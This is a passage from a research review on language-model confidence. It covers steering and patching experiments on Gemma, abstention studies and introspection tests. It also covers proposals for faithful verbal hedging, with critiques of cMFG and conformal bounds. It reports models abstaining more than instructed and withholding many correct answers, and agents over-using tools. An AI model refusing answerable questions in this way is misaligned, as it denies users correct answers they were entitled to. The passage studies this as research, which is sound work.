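Patching corrupts the model's input and then restores one activation. The researchers replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest class. Restoring the activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered none. Restoring the activation at the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but this is weak evidence because the model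 produces the rating directly from that activation.

Noising replaces an activation with its average across questions that received high and low ratings, which removes information specific to the current question. Noising activations at the line break only partly disrupted the ratings, so the model must have other routes to the same information.

These results could also arise if the line break carried only the content of the answer and later layers computed confidence from it. To test this, the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. Inserting an activation from a question with a low confidence rating lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, so the line break carries information about confidence as well as content.

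That information might reflect only how familiar the question is, which is the main rival explanation for many correctness probes. The token just before the answer can be used to test this, because the model has processed the whole question by then. A regression on the activation at that token explained about 20% of the variance in the ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break, and steering, patching and noising that activation had no effect. Familiarity with the question therefore can't fully explain the rating, which also depends on the answer.

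### The route from the answer to the rating

To trace how the information travels, the researchers blocked attention between specific tokens, so that one could not use information from the other. They used a short prompt for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed up to 21%, in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the colon directly to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did.

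The results were less clear for the longer prompt with ten classes, which puts more than 100 tokens between the line break and the colon. Stopping the colon from reading the line break had no effect, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information passes through the tokens in between. Stopping every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, while stopping all of them except the line break changed 40%.

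The line break therefore carries much of the information but not all of it. Information from the answer also reaches other tokens, most of them in the request. The experiments rule out a model that works out its confidence entirely at the final colon, but the model may still evaluate the answer further while it reads the request. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored evaluation as the dominant route, not the only one.

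It is also uncertain whether the model makes the same evaluation in an ordinary conversation. The prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, and this statement may itself trigger the evaluation. Repeating the experiments on plain questions, without that opening, would test this.

### What the rating contains besides token probability

Gemma's stated confidence seems to reflect more than how readily it produced its answer, as measured by token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and lowest value, together explained only 10% of the variance in its ratings. Adding the activation at the line break explained another 38%.

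Kumaran and colleagues relate this to the distinction between first-order and second-order confidence in research on human decisions. First-order confidence is the strength of the evidence that produced a decision. Second-order confidence evaluates the decision using partly separate information, so it can reveal an error after the decision is made. They read the extra 38% as a sign of second-order confidence.

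The information in the rating beyond token probability did not make it a better guide to correctness. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the rating's 0.71.

The main pattern also appeared when Gemma rated its confidence from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics problems and MMLU questions. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, although steering had a weaker effect in that model. Qwen's ratings had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65.

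Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, gave mixed results. Patching and swapping at the line break worked, but noising had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout the reasoning, with the most at its end, so the model could probably get that information from the reasoning instead of the line break. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low ratings for the experiments.

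### Four phases with the same 1,000 questions

A model could form a confidence and still ignore it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, adjusted by temperature scaling. In a separate run, they asked for a stated confidence with the same ten ratings as before.
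2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations on 500 of these questions.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

The confidence from phase 1 is useful because the model had no option to abstain at that point, so the measurement can't simply reflect a decision to do so. For phase 2, the researchers fitted a logistic regression,

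$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C c+\beta_D d)}}$$

where $c$ is the phase 1 confidence from token probability and $d$ measures how easy the question is, as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right. The implied threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. For Gemma, on a question of average difficulty, the exponent's sum is $2.14-5.57c$, which is zero at a confidence of 0.38. At a confidence of 0.3 the fitted chance of abstaining is 61%, and at 0.6 it is 23%.

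| | Right in phase 1 | Abstained in phase 2 | Implied threshold | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27% or 31% | 38% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

(The paper gives 27.2% for Gemma's abstentions, but its figure for the share of questions answered implies 31.2%.)

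The 77% threshold for GPT-4o is doubtful. It comes from a regression on both confidence and difficulty. A regression on confidence alone has published coefficients of 2.746 and −4.871, which put the threshold at 56%. Adding difficulty barely improved the fit and shouldn't move the threshold by 20 points.

In GPT-4o, confidence had roughly ten times the effect on abstention of question difficulty, subject matter or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. Confidence was the best predictor tested, but it doesn't fully explain abstention. The regression on confidence alone scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over a constant guess and 1 means perfect prediction.

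The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in phase 2. The exclusion is reasonable because so few abstentions leave little to model, but it limits the conclusion to models that abstain fairly often when given the option. It is also unclear whether Llama lacked a usable confidence signal or had one and answered anyway.

### Steering the decision to abstain

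Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the 500 questions in phase 3. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share it answered rose from a third of all questions to nearly all of them.

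The vector could have worked by changing the model's confidence or by changing how much confidence the model requires before it answers. A mediation analysis estimated how much of the effect passed through each path. It measured the change in confidence as the change in the gap between the probability of the best real option and the probability of abstaining. One unit of steering raised this gap by 0.107, and each unit of the gap lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the two gives 0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of 0.82. A change in the decision rule accounted for 26%. These shares are only a rough guide, because the remaining direct effect was 0.32, or 39% of the total, which brings the sum of the three parts to more than 100%.

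The 67% has a more serious problem. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than the best of the other four. The gap used to measure confidence is therefore almost the same thing as the decision, and it was bound to explain much of the effect.

The steering vector has a similar weakness. The researchers built it from phase 2 questions with large and small gaps, to match the setting in which they applied it. The average probability of abstaining was 0.27 on the small-gap questions and 0.12 on the large-gap ones. The vector may therefore represent a general tendency to pick the fifth option as well as a lack of confidence in the other four. Building it from phase 1, which had no fifth option, would help separate the two.

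The link between phase 1 confidence and later abstention doesn't have this problem, but it is a correlation. The argument that confidence drives abstention depends on combining the two kinds of evidence, and the steering evidence comes from a single model.

### Following a stated threshold

A model that followed the phase 4 instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold passed its own confidence. The researchers summarized the actual switching point as

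$$T_{50}=\text{shift}+\text{scale}\times\text{confidence}$$

with both sides in percent, so perfect obedience means a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. GPT-4o had a shift of −97.6 and a scale of 1.80. At 80% confidence its switching point was therefore 46%, and it often abstained when the instruction called for an answer. At the same confidence, the switching point was about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, so all four were too cautious by this measure.

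Adding phase 1 confidence to the stated threshold raised the regression's score for predicting GPT-4o's abstentions from 0.11 to 0.24 on the scale above. For Gemma the score rose only from 0.34 to 0.37, so its decisions depended mostly on the stated threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. The result therefore shows that Gemma can take account of a threshold under a suitable prompt, but it doesn't establish that Gemma usually does so.

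### A real confidence that is a poor guide to truth

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did in all four models. But stated confidence helped predict abstention in every model, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43, so stated confidence is not just a noisier copy of token probability.

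To look for a common source of the two confidence measures, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its phase 1 answer. The activations explained 58% of the variance in confidence from token probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding either measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. In this test the signal is already present before the answer, presumably because the model has processed the four options by then. Activations at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither measure.

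The same activations were much worse at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59 at best. The information the correctness probe found beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention (0.51, about chance). Gemma's decision to abstain therefore seems to follow its confidence, with no sign that it also uses separate information about whether the answer is right. Other tokens might hold more information about correctness, since Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the tokens of the answer itself.

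Something else in the activations predicted abstention, with an AUROC of 0.77 after accounting for both confidence measures. Question difficulty and subject matter didn't explain it, and Kumaran and colleagues don't know what it is. Confidence therefore isn't the only influence on the decision to abstain.

GPT-4o's results show the drawback of abstaining based on a weak signal. The option to abstain cut its wrong answers from 363 to 134 per 1,000 questions, but it also cut its right answers from 637 to 300. Losing 337 right answers to avoid 229 errors is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, whereas abstaining on the same number at random would have left it unchanged.

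Even if a developer gets a model to act on its confidence, the model can therefore still make many errors. Avoiding those errors without withholding so many correct answers would require a better confidence signal. Training for calibration provides one mainly on questions like those in the training set.

### Evidence for and against self-knowledge

These findings bear on a wider dispute over whether a model's reports about itself draw on its internal states. Models are trained on a great deal of human writing about doubt and could imitate it, so *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measured models' behavior instead of using self-reports.

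In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so a model that can use its own confidence should keep the questions it would get right. Ackerman compared each decision with the model's earlier answer to the same question, controlling for topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty. Many models showed a significant correlation, but few did so on all four question sets, and the highest correlation for any of the 17 models was 0.3. Newer models generally did better.

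The correlation with correctness could be low because a model's confidence is inaccurate, even if the model uses it well. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions about whether to delegate with the entropy of the model's earlier probabilities over the options. That correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, which is consistent with the finding that Gemma acts on a confidence only loosely related to whether its answers are correct. Post-training may partly explain why the correlation wasn't higher, because some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had got everything right.

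A second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. Some recent models changed their answers more often than they did when he said the earlier answer had been lost. The effect was modest, and the models that succeeded were not always the ones that delegated well.

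Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, set a stricter test. A model that reports on its own state should predict its own behavior better than it predicts the behavior of a nearly identical model. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English.

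Most models did well by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about individual pairs (a kappa of about 0.25). A model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The similarity between two models explained how well the judgments of one matched the probabilities of the other, and being the same model didn't improve the match further. Song and colleagues conclude that the models had no privileged access to their own knowledge of grammar.

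This doesn't contradict the Gemma results, because judging a sentence differs from rating an answer and none of the 21 models was a Gemma model. Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests that internal states can control a refusal, although the state they describe is how familiar a name is. Kumaran and colleagues cite a separate 2025 Anthropic report as evidence that models have some introspective awareness, but leave open whether Gemma's ratings involve introspection in a strong sense.

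Neither Gemma study compared the model's ratings of its answers with ratings of the same answers by a similar model, such as a second Gemma trained from a different random starting point. If the second model's ratings tracked the first model's confidence as well as the first model's own ratings did, the evaluation at the line break would be a judgment about the question and answer that any similar model could make. If they tracked it less well, that would be evidence that Gemma's ratings use some information about its own state.

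## Faithful uncertainty: a proposal to qualify doubtful answers instead of withholding them

When GPT-4o could abstain on SimpleQA questions, it withheld more right answers than wrong ones. In their May 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that any model that abstains will withhold right answers too, unless its confidence separates them from wrong ones very well. They propose that a model should instead give its doubtful answers with a hedge, such as "probably". The hedge should match how consistently the model gives that answer, which they call faithful uncertainty.

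### What abstention costs

To show how many right answers are lost when a system withholds doubtful ones, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. Right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped a great deal (AUROC 0.71). They then adjusted the confidences until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration could not explain the result. A system that abstains below a confidence threshold can cut its wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, but it also discards 52% of its right answers.

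| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above the threshold | 36 | 5 |
| Confidence below the threshold | 39 | 20 |

A system that abstains shows the reader only the answers in the first row, while one that hedges also shows those in the second row and marks them as doubtful, although about two thirds of them are right.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Of the 41 answers it still gives, 5 are wrong, or about 12%. A hospital that wants at most 5% of the answers it receives to be wrong would need a far higher threshold. With the simulation's distributions, that threshold would discard about 97% of the right answers. The exact figure depends heavily on how the simulation treats confidences close to 1, but the stricter target clearly discards many more right answers.

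The share of right answers lost falls as discrimination improves, to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Yona and colleagues put the published AUROCs for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, a range that includes the average of 0.79 for semantic entropy. Liang and colleagues reached 0.965 on PopQA with a classifier trained on marked answers, so Yona and colleagues' description of 0.95 as far above any reported method for such questions is too strong. But Liang's result is for one small model on one set of questions, and such classifiers often do worse on other questions.

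An AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors, so Yona and colleagues want researchers to plot the full curve of right answers kept against errors made. A method reported to reduce hallucinations may only make the model refuse more often, which moves it to a different point on the same curve.

They see a similar trade-off in results from SimpleQA Verified. Most frontier models rarely declined a question and made many errors, while the models with few errors declined often and withheld some correct answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. This is weaker evidence that models are limited in how well they can separate their right answers from their wrong ones, because the results also depend on how readily developers choose to let their models guess.

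### Matching the words to the samples

The measure of faithfulness comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* It compares two numbers for each claim $A$ in a response. The first is the model's intrinsic confidence, the share of $k$ further sampled answers that do not contradict the claim:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=1-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[A\text{ contradicts }A_i]$$

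The second is decisiveness, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording. In practice, a second language model estimates it. The faithfulness of a response $R$ is 1 minus the average gap over its claims:

$$F(R)=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A(R)|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal A(R)}|\mathrm{dec}(A)-\mathrm{conf}(A)|$$

where $\mathcal A(R)$ is the set of claims in the response.

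Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, saying Sydney six times, Canberra three times and Melbourne once. Its intrinsic confidence in Sydney is 0.6. If it writes "It is certainly Sydney" and the judge gives "certainly" a decisiveness of 1, the faithfulness is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it writes "It is probably Sydney" and the judge gives "probably" 0.65, the faithfulness is 0.95. Excessive doubt also lowers the score. "It is unlikely to be Sydney", with a decisiveness of 0.25, would score 0.65.

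Counting contradictions avoids one of the errors of semantic entropy. "1998" and "1 October 1998" do not contradict each other, so a model that gives both keeps its full confidence. But the judge is instructed to treat a refusal as contradicting nothing, so if a model answers once and declines to answer in all 20 further attempts, its confidence in the one answer is 1.

### Faithful and wrong

"It is probably Sydney" is faithful but wrong, because Australia's capital is Canberra. If all ten samples had been Sydney, "It is certainly Sydney" would have a perfect faithfulness score. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them.

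An evaluator can score the faithfulness of a single response without knowing the right answer, because faithfulness compares the response's wording with the model's other answers, whereas calibration compares confidence with the truth. The 2024 paper gives two reasons to prefer faithfulness. First, if a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, calibration requires the same hedge on every answer, which doesn't help the reader decide which ones to check. Second, a model that has learned a conspiracy theory from its training text may be very consistent about it, and a calibrated hedge would then misrepresent that consistency.

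Faithfulness should also be easier to learn, since it depends only on information inside the model. Yax and colleagues found that on unfamiliar topics, trained confidence followed the consistency of the answers more closely than their accuracy. This is a calibration failure, but it is close to what faithful uncertainty requires.

However, readers usually want to know whether the answer is true. A faithful hedge tells them this only as far as the model's sampled confidence matches its accuracy, and post-training often weakens that match. A model that gives the same answer to a question every time it is sampled after reward training could faithfully write "certainly" and still be wrong on four questions in ten. Yona and colleagues recognize this problem and call for post-training methods that preserve the base model's uncertainty.

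### A score that a constant hedge can reach

If a model is consistent on nearly every question, it can get a high average faithfulness without ever hedging. To compare models fairly, the 2024 study groups responses by intrinsic confidence and gives each level of confidence equal weight. The result, called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), is

$$\mathrm{cMFG}=\int_0^1\mathbb E\bigl[F(R)\mid \mathrm{conf}(R)=v\bigr]\,dv$$

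A model that always sounds certain has a faithfulness score equal to its confidence $v$, which averages 0.5. With a plain prompt, the five Gemini and GPT models in the study scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them hedged. When the prompt asked the models to hedge, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA and GPT-4 reached 0.63, but every other result was below 0.60.

The 2024 study treats 0.5 as the score for any decisiveness unrelated to confidence, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) repeats this, but the formula doesn't support it. If a model wrote "possibly" on every answer and the judge gave that word 0.5, the average gap from a confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1 would be 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Decisiveness chosen uniformly at random would score about 0.67. The score therefore shares a weakness with ECE, since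 a constant hedge would have beaten every model in the study while giving no information about any particular answer.

A cMFG of 0.75 is consistent with indiscriminate hedging but doesn't prove it, so interpreting the score also requires another measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

### Prompting for faithful hedges

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without any instruction to express doubt, the models had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54. The best of several simple instructions for each question set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Across question sets and prompts, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

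They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer system prompts. The most effective ones described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.57 with a basic request for hedges to 0.75, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. Accuracy hardly changed. Prompts with the examples but not the description still raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 0.68 or 0.69, so most of its gain came from encouraging the model to use a wider range of hedges.

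Liu and colleagues also report that methods designed to match confidence to accuracy can greatly reduce faithfulness. Two of these methods scored between 0.10 and 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the basic request. If every level of confidence occurred, even the worst possible wording would score 0.25 under the definition, so nearly all of those low scores would be impossible. Missing levels may explain them, so they are poor evidence that calibration and faithfulness conflict.

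Later work has changed how researchers calculate the score. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores individual steps of a model's reasoning and averages only over the range of confidence the model uses. It also checked its judge against people's ratings of decisiveness and found a correlation of 0.88 on short texts. Liu and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.67 on their own short-answer test, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 study's prompt. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they use the same formula.

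### Training the hedge into the model

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often the other samples contradicted each answer. A second model wrote wording into each answer to match its confidence, such as "likely" for 0.6 and "certain" for anything above 0.9. The three models trained on these reworded answers, so the researchers didn't need to know which answers were right.

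On new PopQA questions, cMFG rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to 0.71, 0.78 and 0.79 for the three models. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did almost as well on two other sets of trivia questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Training for calibration transferred less evenly, which makes sense if a model can detect its own inconsistency on new questions.

The hedges varied, but many were of little use. On PopQA, where OLMo was right only about a fifth of the time, it labeled 34% of its answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". Saying it is almost impossible that a certain person directed a film expresses the model's doubt, but gives the reader little more than "I don't know". It could also mislead, since an answer isn't impossible just because ten samples all disagree.

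Eikema and colleagues trained another version to predict a confidence score instead of writing a hedge. Its cMFG on PopQA was slightly higher than the hedging version's, at 0.81 compared with 0.78. But it gave fewer than 1% of answers a confidence above 0.7 and none above 0.8, so it never singled out the answers that the model gave most consistently. Its high score comes partly from the way cMFG favours values near the middle.

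### Steering the expressed doubt

Steering can also change how much doubt a model expresses. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a steering vector by contrasting questions that a model answered with strong hedges and questions it answered decisively. Adding the vector made three models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. The researchers then used the vector to bring each answer's expressed doubt closer to the semantic entropy of the model's samples.

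| Llama 3.1 8B, average of three question sets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong, with a hedge | none counted | 3.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 10 percentage points, but only 3.4 points of that decrease came from errors that were now hedged. The rest came from questions the model now refused to answer, so steering worked mainly by increasing abstention. The result was still good, because wrong answers, confident and hedged combined, fell by 6.7 points while right answers fell by 2.1. The correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy also rose from 0.34 to 0.55, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a cMFG score alone.

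### A number, a hedge or a guaranteed rate

A developer can replace the binary label with a number, a verbal hedge or a rule for abstaining. A number is the most precise and lets the reader choose the threshold. A hedge is less precise, but it reads naturally and can give the reason for the doubt. For example, a reader can respond to "It depends on which film you mean" by clarifying the question, but might respond to "I don't recall the director" by looking the answer up.

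An abstention rule makes the decision for the reader. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from past examples, can attach a guarantee to such a rule. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) score the uncertainty of a model's answers to $n$ marked questions. One such score, perplexity, is low when the model assigned high probability to the tokens it wrote. The developer chooses the share of questions the model should answer, $1-\alpha$, and sets the threshold so that about this share of the marked questions has scores at or below it. The model answers a new question only if its score is at or below the threshold.

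The chance that the model answers a new question is then between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. For the accuracy of the answers it gives, Xu and colleagues derive the bound

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{answered})\;\ge\;\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac cn$$

Here $c$ is the number of marked questions the model got right, and $1-\beta$ is a slightly cautious estimate of the share of those right answers that the threshold keeps.

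Suppose a developer has 999 marked questions, of which the model got 599 right, and wants it to answer 60% of new ones. The threshold is the 600th lowest uncertainty score. If 480 of the right answers fall at or below it, then $1-\beta=480/600=0.8$ and the bound is 79.8%, almost exactly the model's accuracy on the 600 marked questions that passed. If the uncertainty score had nothing to do with correctness, about 360 right answers would pass and the bound would be about 60%, no better than answering everything. The guarantee therefore can't make up for a score that does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. With Xu and colleagues' own score, computed from hidden activations, accuracy on the answered questions averaged 75% across six sets of questions.

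The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the marked questions and the new one could swap places without changing the statistics. A hospital that sets the threshold with exam questions and then uses the model for patients' questions breaks this assumption. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same question and that the marking is correct. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all questions, so the model could do well on geography and badly on birthdays.

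The accuracy bound also uses the model's accuracy on the marked questions, $c/n$, as its true accuracy, but this is only an estimate. With 999 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The bound on how often the model answers doesn't have this problem.

Xu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by Yadkori and colleagues, which limits the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. Yona and colleagues held the same quantity to 5% in their simulation. A system can meet such a limit by rarely answering, even if many of its answers are wrong, so a limit on the share of given answers that are wrong is more useful to a reader.

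### How people respond to expressed doubt

A faithful hedge is useful only if readers infer roughly the level of confidence it is meant to convey. Yona and colleagues (2024) compared their judge's scores for common hedges with a survey of the probabilities that people assign to them. The averages mostly agreed, but people assigned considerably different probabilities to the same phrase. A numerical probability avoids this ambiguity, although readers may still give it too much or too little weight.

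In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its responses included first-person hedges, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They relied less on its wrong answers, though some still followed them. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

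Without such signals, readers tend to trust models too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people got better at judging its accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

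These experiments support expressing doubt, but the benefit depends on which answers the model hedges. If it hedges its right answers as often as its wrong ones, readers will distrust both, and they may learn to ignore hedges. Short experiments also can't show how people respond after months of seeing "probably" in every other answer.

### Objections to hedged answers

Some product developers may worry that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without changing the rest of the response, and that their proposal doesn't cover creative writing. Liu and colleagues found that 83% of the time, people preferred responses from their improved prompts to responses from a basic request for hedges. That comparison didn't include plain, decisive answers, so it doesn't show whether people want hedges at all.

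A more serious objection is that hedging can excuse errors. In the simulation, hedging the answers below the threshold cuts confident errors from 25 to 5 per 100 questions, but all 25 answers are still wrong. The hallucination count falls only because Yona and colleagues do not count hedged errors as hallucinations. A developer could lower the count further by hedging more, and cMFG would not reliably detect this. Reporting total errors alongside the accuracy of answers at each level of hedging would reveal it.

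A model may also learn to hedge without using its own uncertainty, for example whenever a question contains a rare name. Yona and colleagues want tests that change a model's internal state and check whether its hedges change too, much as the Gemma experiments did for stated confidence. Training is difficult too, because a hedge that matched the model's uncertainty when the training data was made may be wrong once the model has learned more facts.

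Hedges also don't suit every use. Payment software must either approve a payment or not, so an answer of "probably" isn't enough. The developer needs a numerical confidence and a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error would be, or a person who reviews the doubtful cases. Faithful uncertainty is more useful to someone who can check an answer before acting on it.

Others object that better probes might separate true answers from false ones, so that abstaining would withhold few correct answers. Yona and colleagues support the search for such probes but doubt that models encode the truth of every obscure fact. The two approaches are compatible, since a model could also use a better signal of correctness to decide which answers to hedge.

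### When an agent should search

Yona and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of its own uncertainty becomes more important when the model can look up facts with tools such as a search engine, because it has to decide when to search and how much to trust what it finds. They cite several studies in which such models, called agents, used tools more often than needed.

The two models with ten answers each show how confidence can help an agent decide when to search. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a search gives the right answer 95% of the time, and each search subtracts 0.1 points. Searching then scores 0.85 on average, so an agent should search whenever its confidence is below 0.85. Model B would answer the five questions at 0.9 itself and search for the five at 0.3. If its confidence is accurate, its expected total is 4.5 + 4.75 − 0.5 = 8.75. Model A, with a confidence of 0.6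 in every answer, would search all ten times and get an expected 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Both do much better than the 6 they would get without searching, but only B can use its confidence to skip some searches.

Benchmarks that score only the final answer largely fail to measure this difference. Yona and colleagues propose that tests also penalize an agent for looking up facts it can already recall, or for accepting a source that conflicts with them.

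The second penalty makes sense only if what the agent "knows" is true. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, a faithful agent has no reason to search. If it finds a page that correctly gives Canberra, its strong confidence counts against the page. An agent that decides whether to search based on its uncertainty would therefore skip the search when it is consistently wrong. When an error would have serious consequences, it is safer for the agent to search even if its confidence is high.
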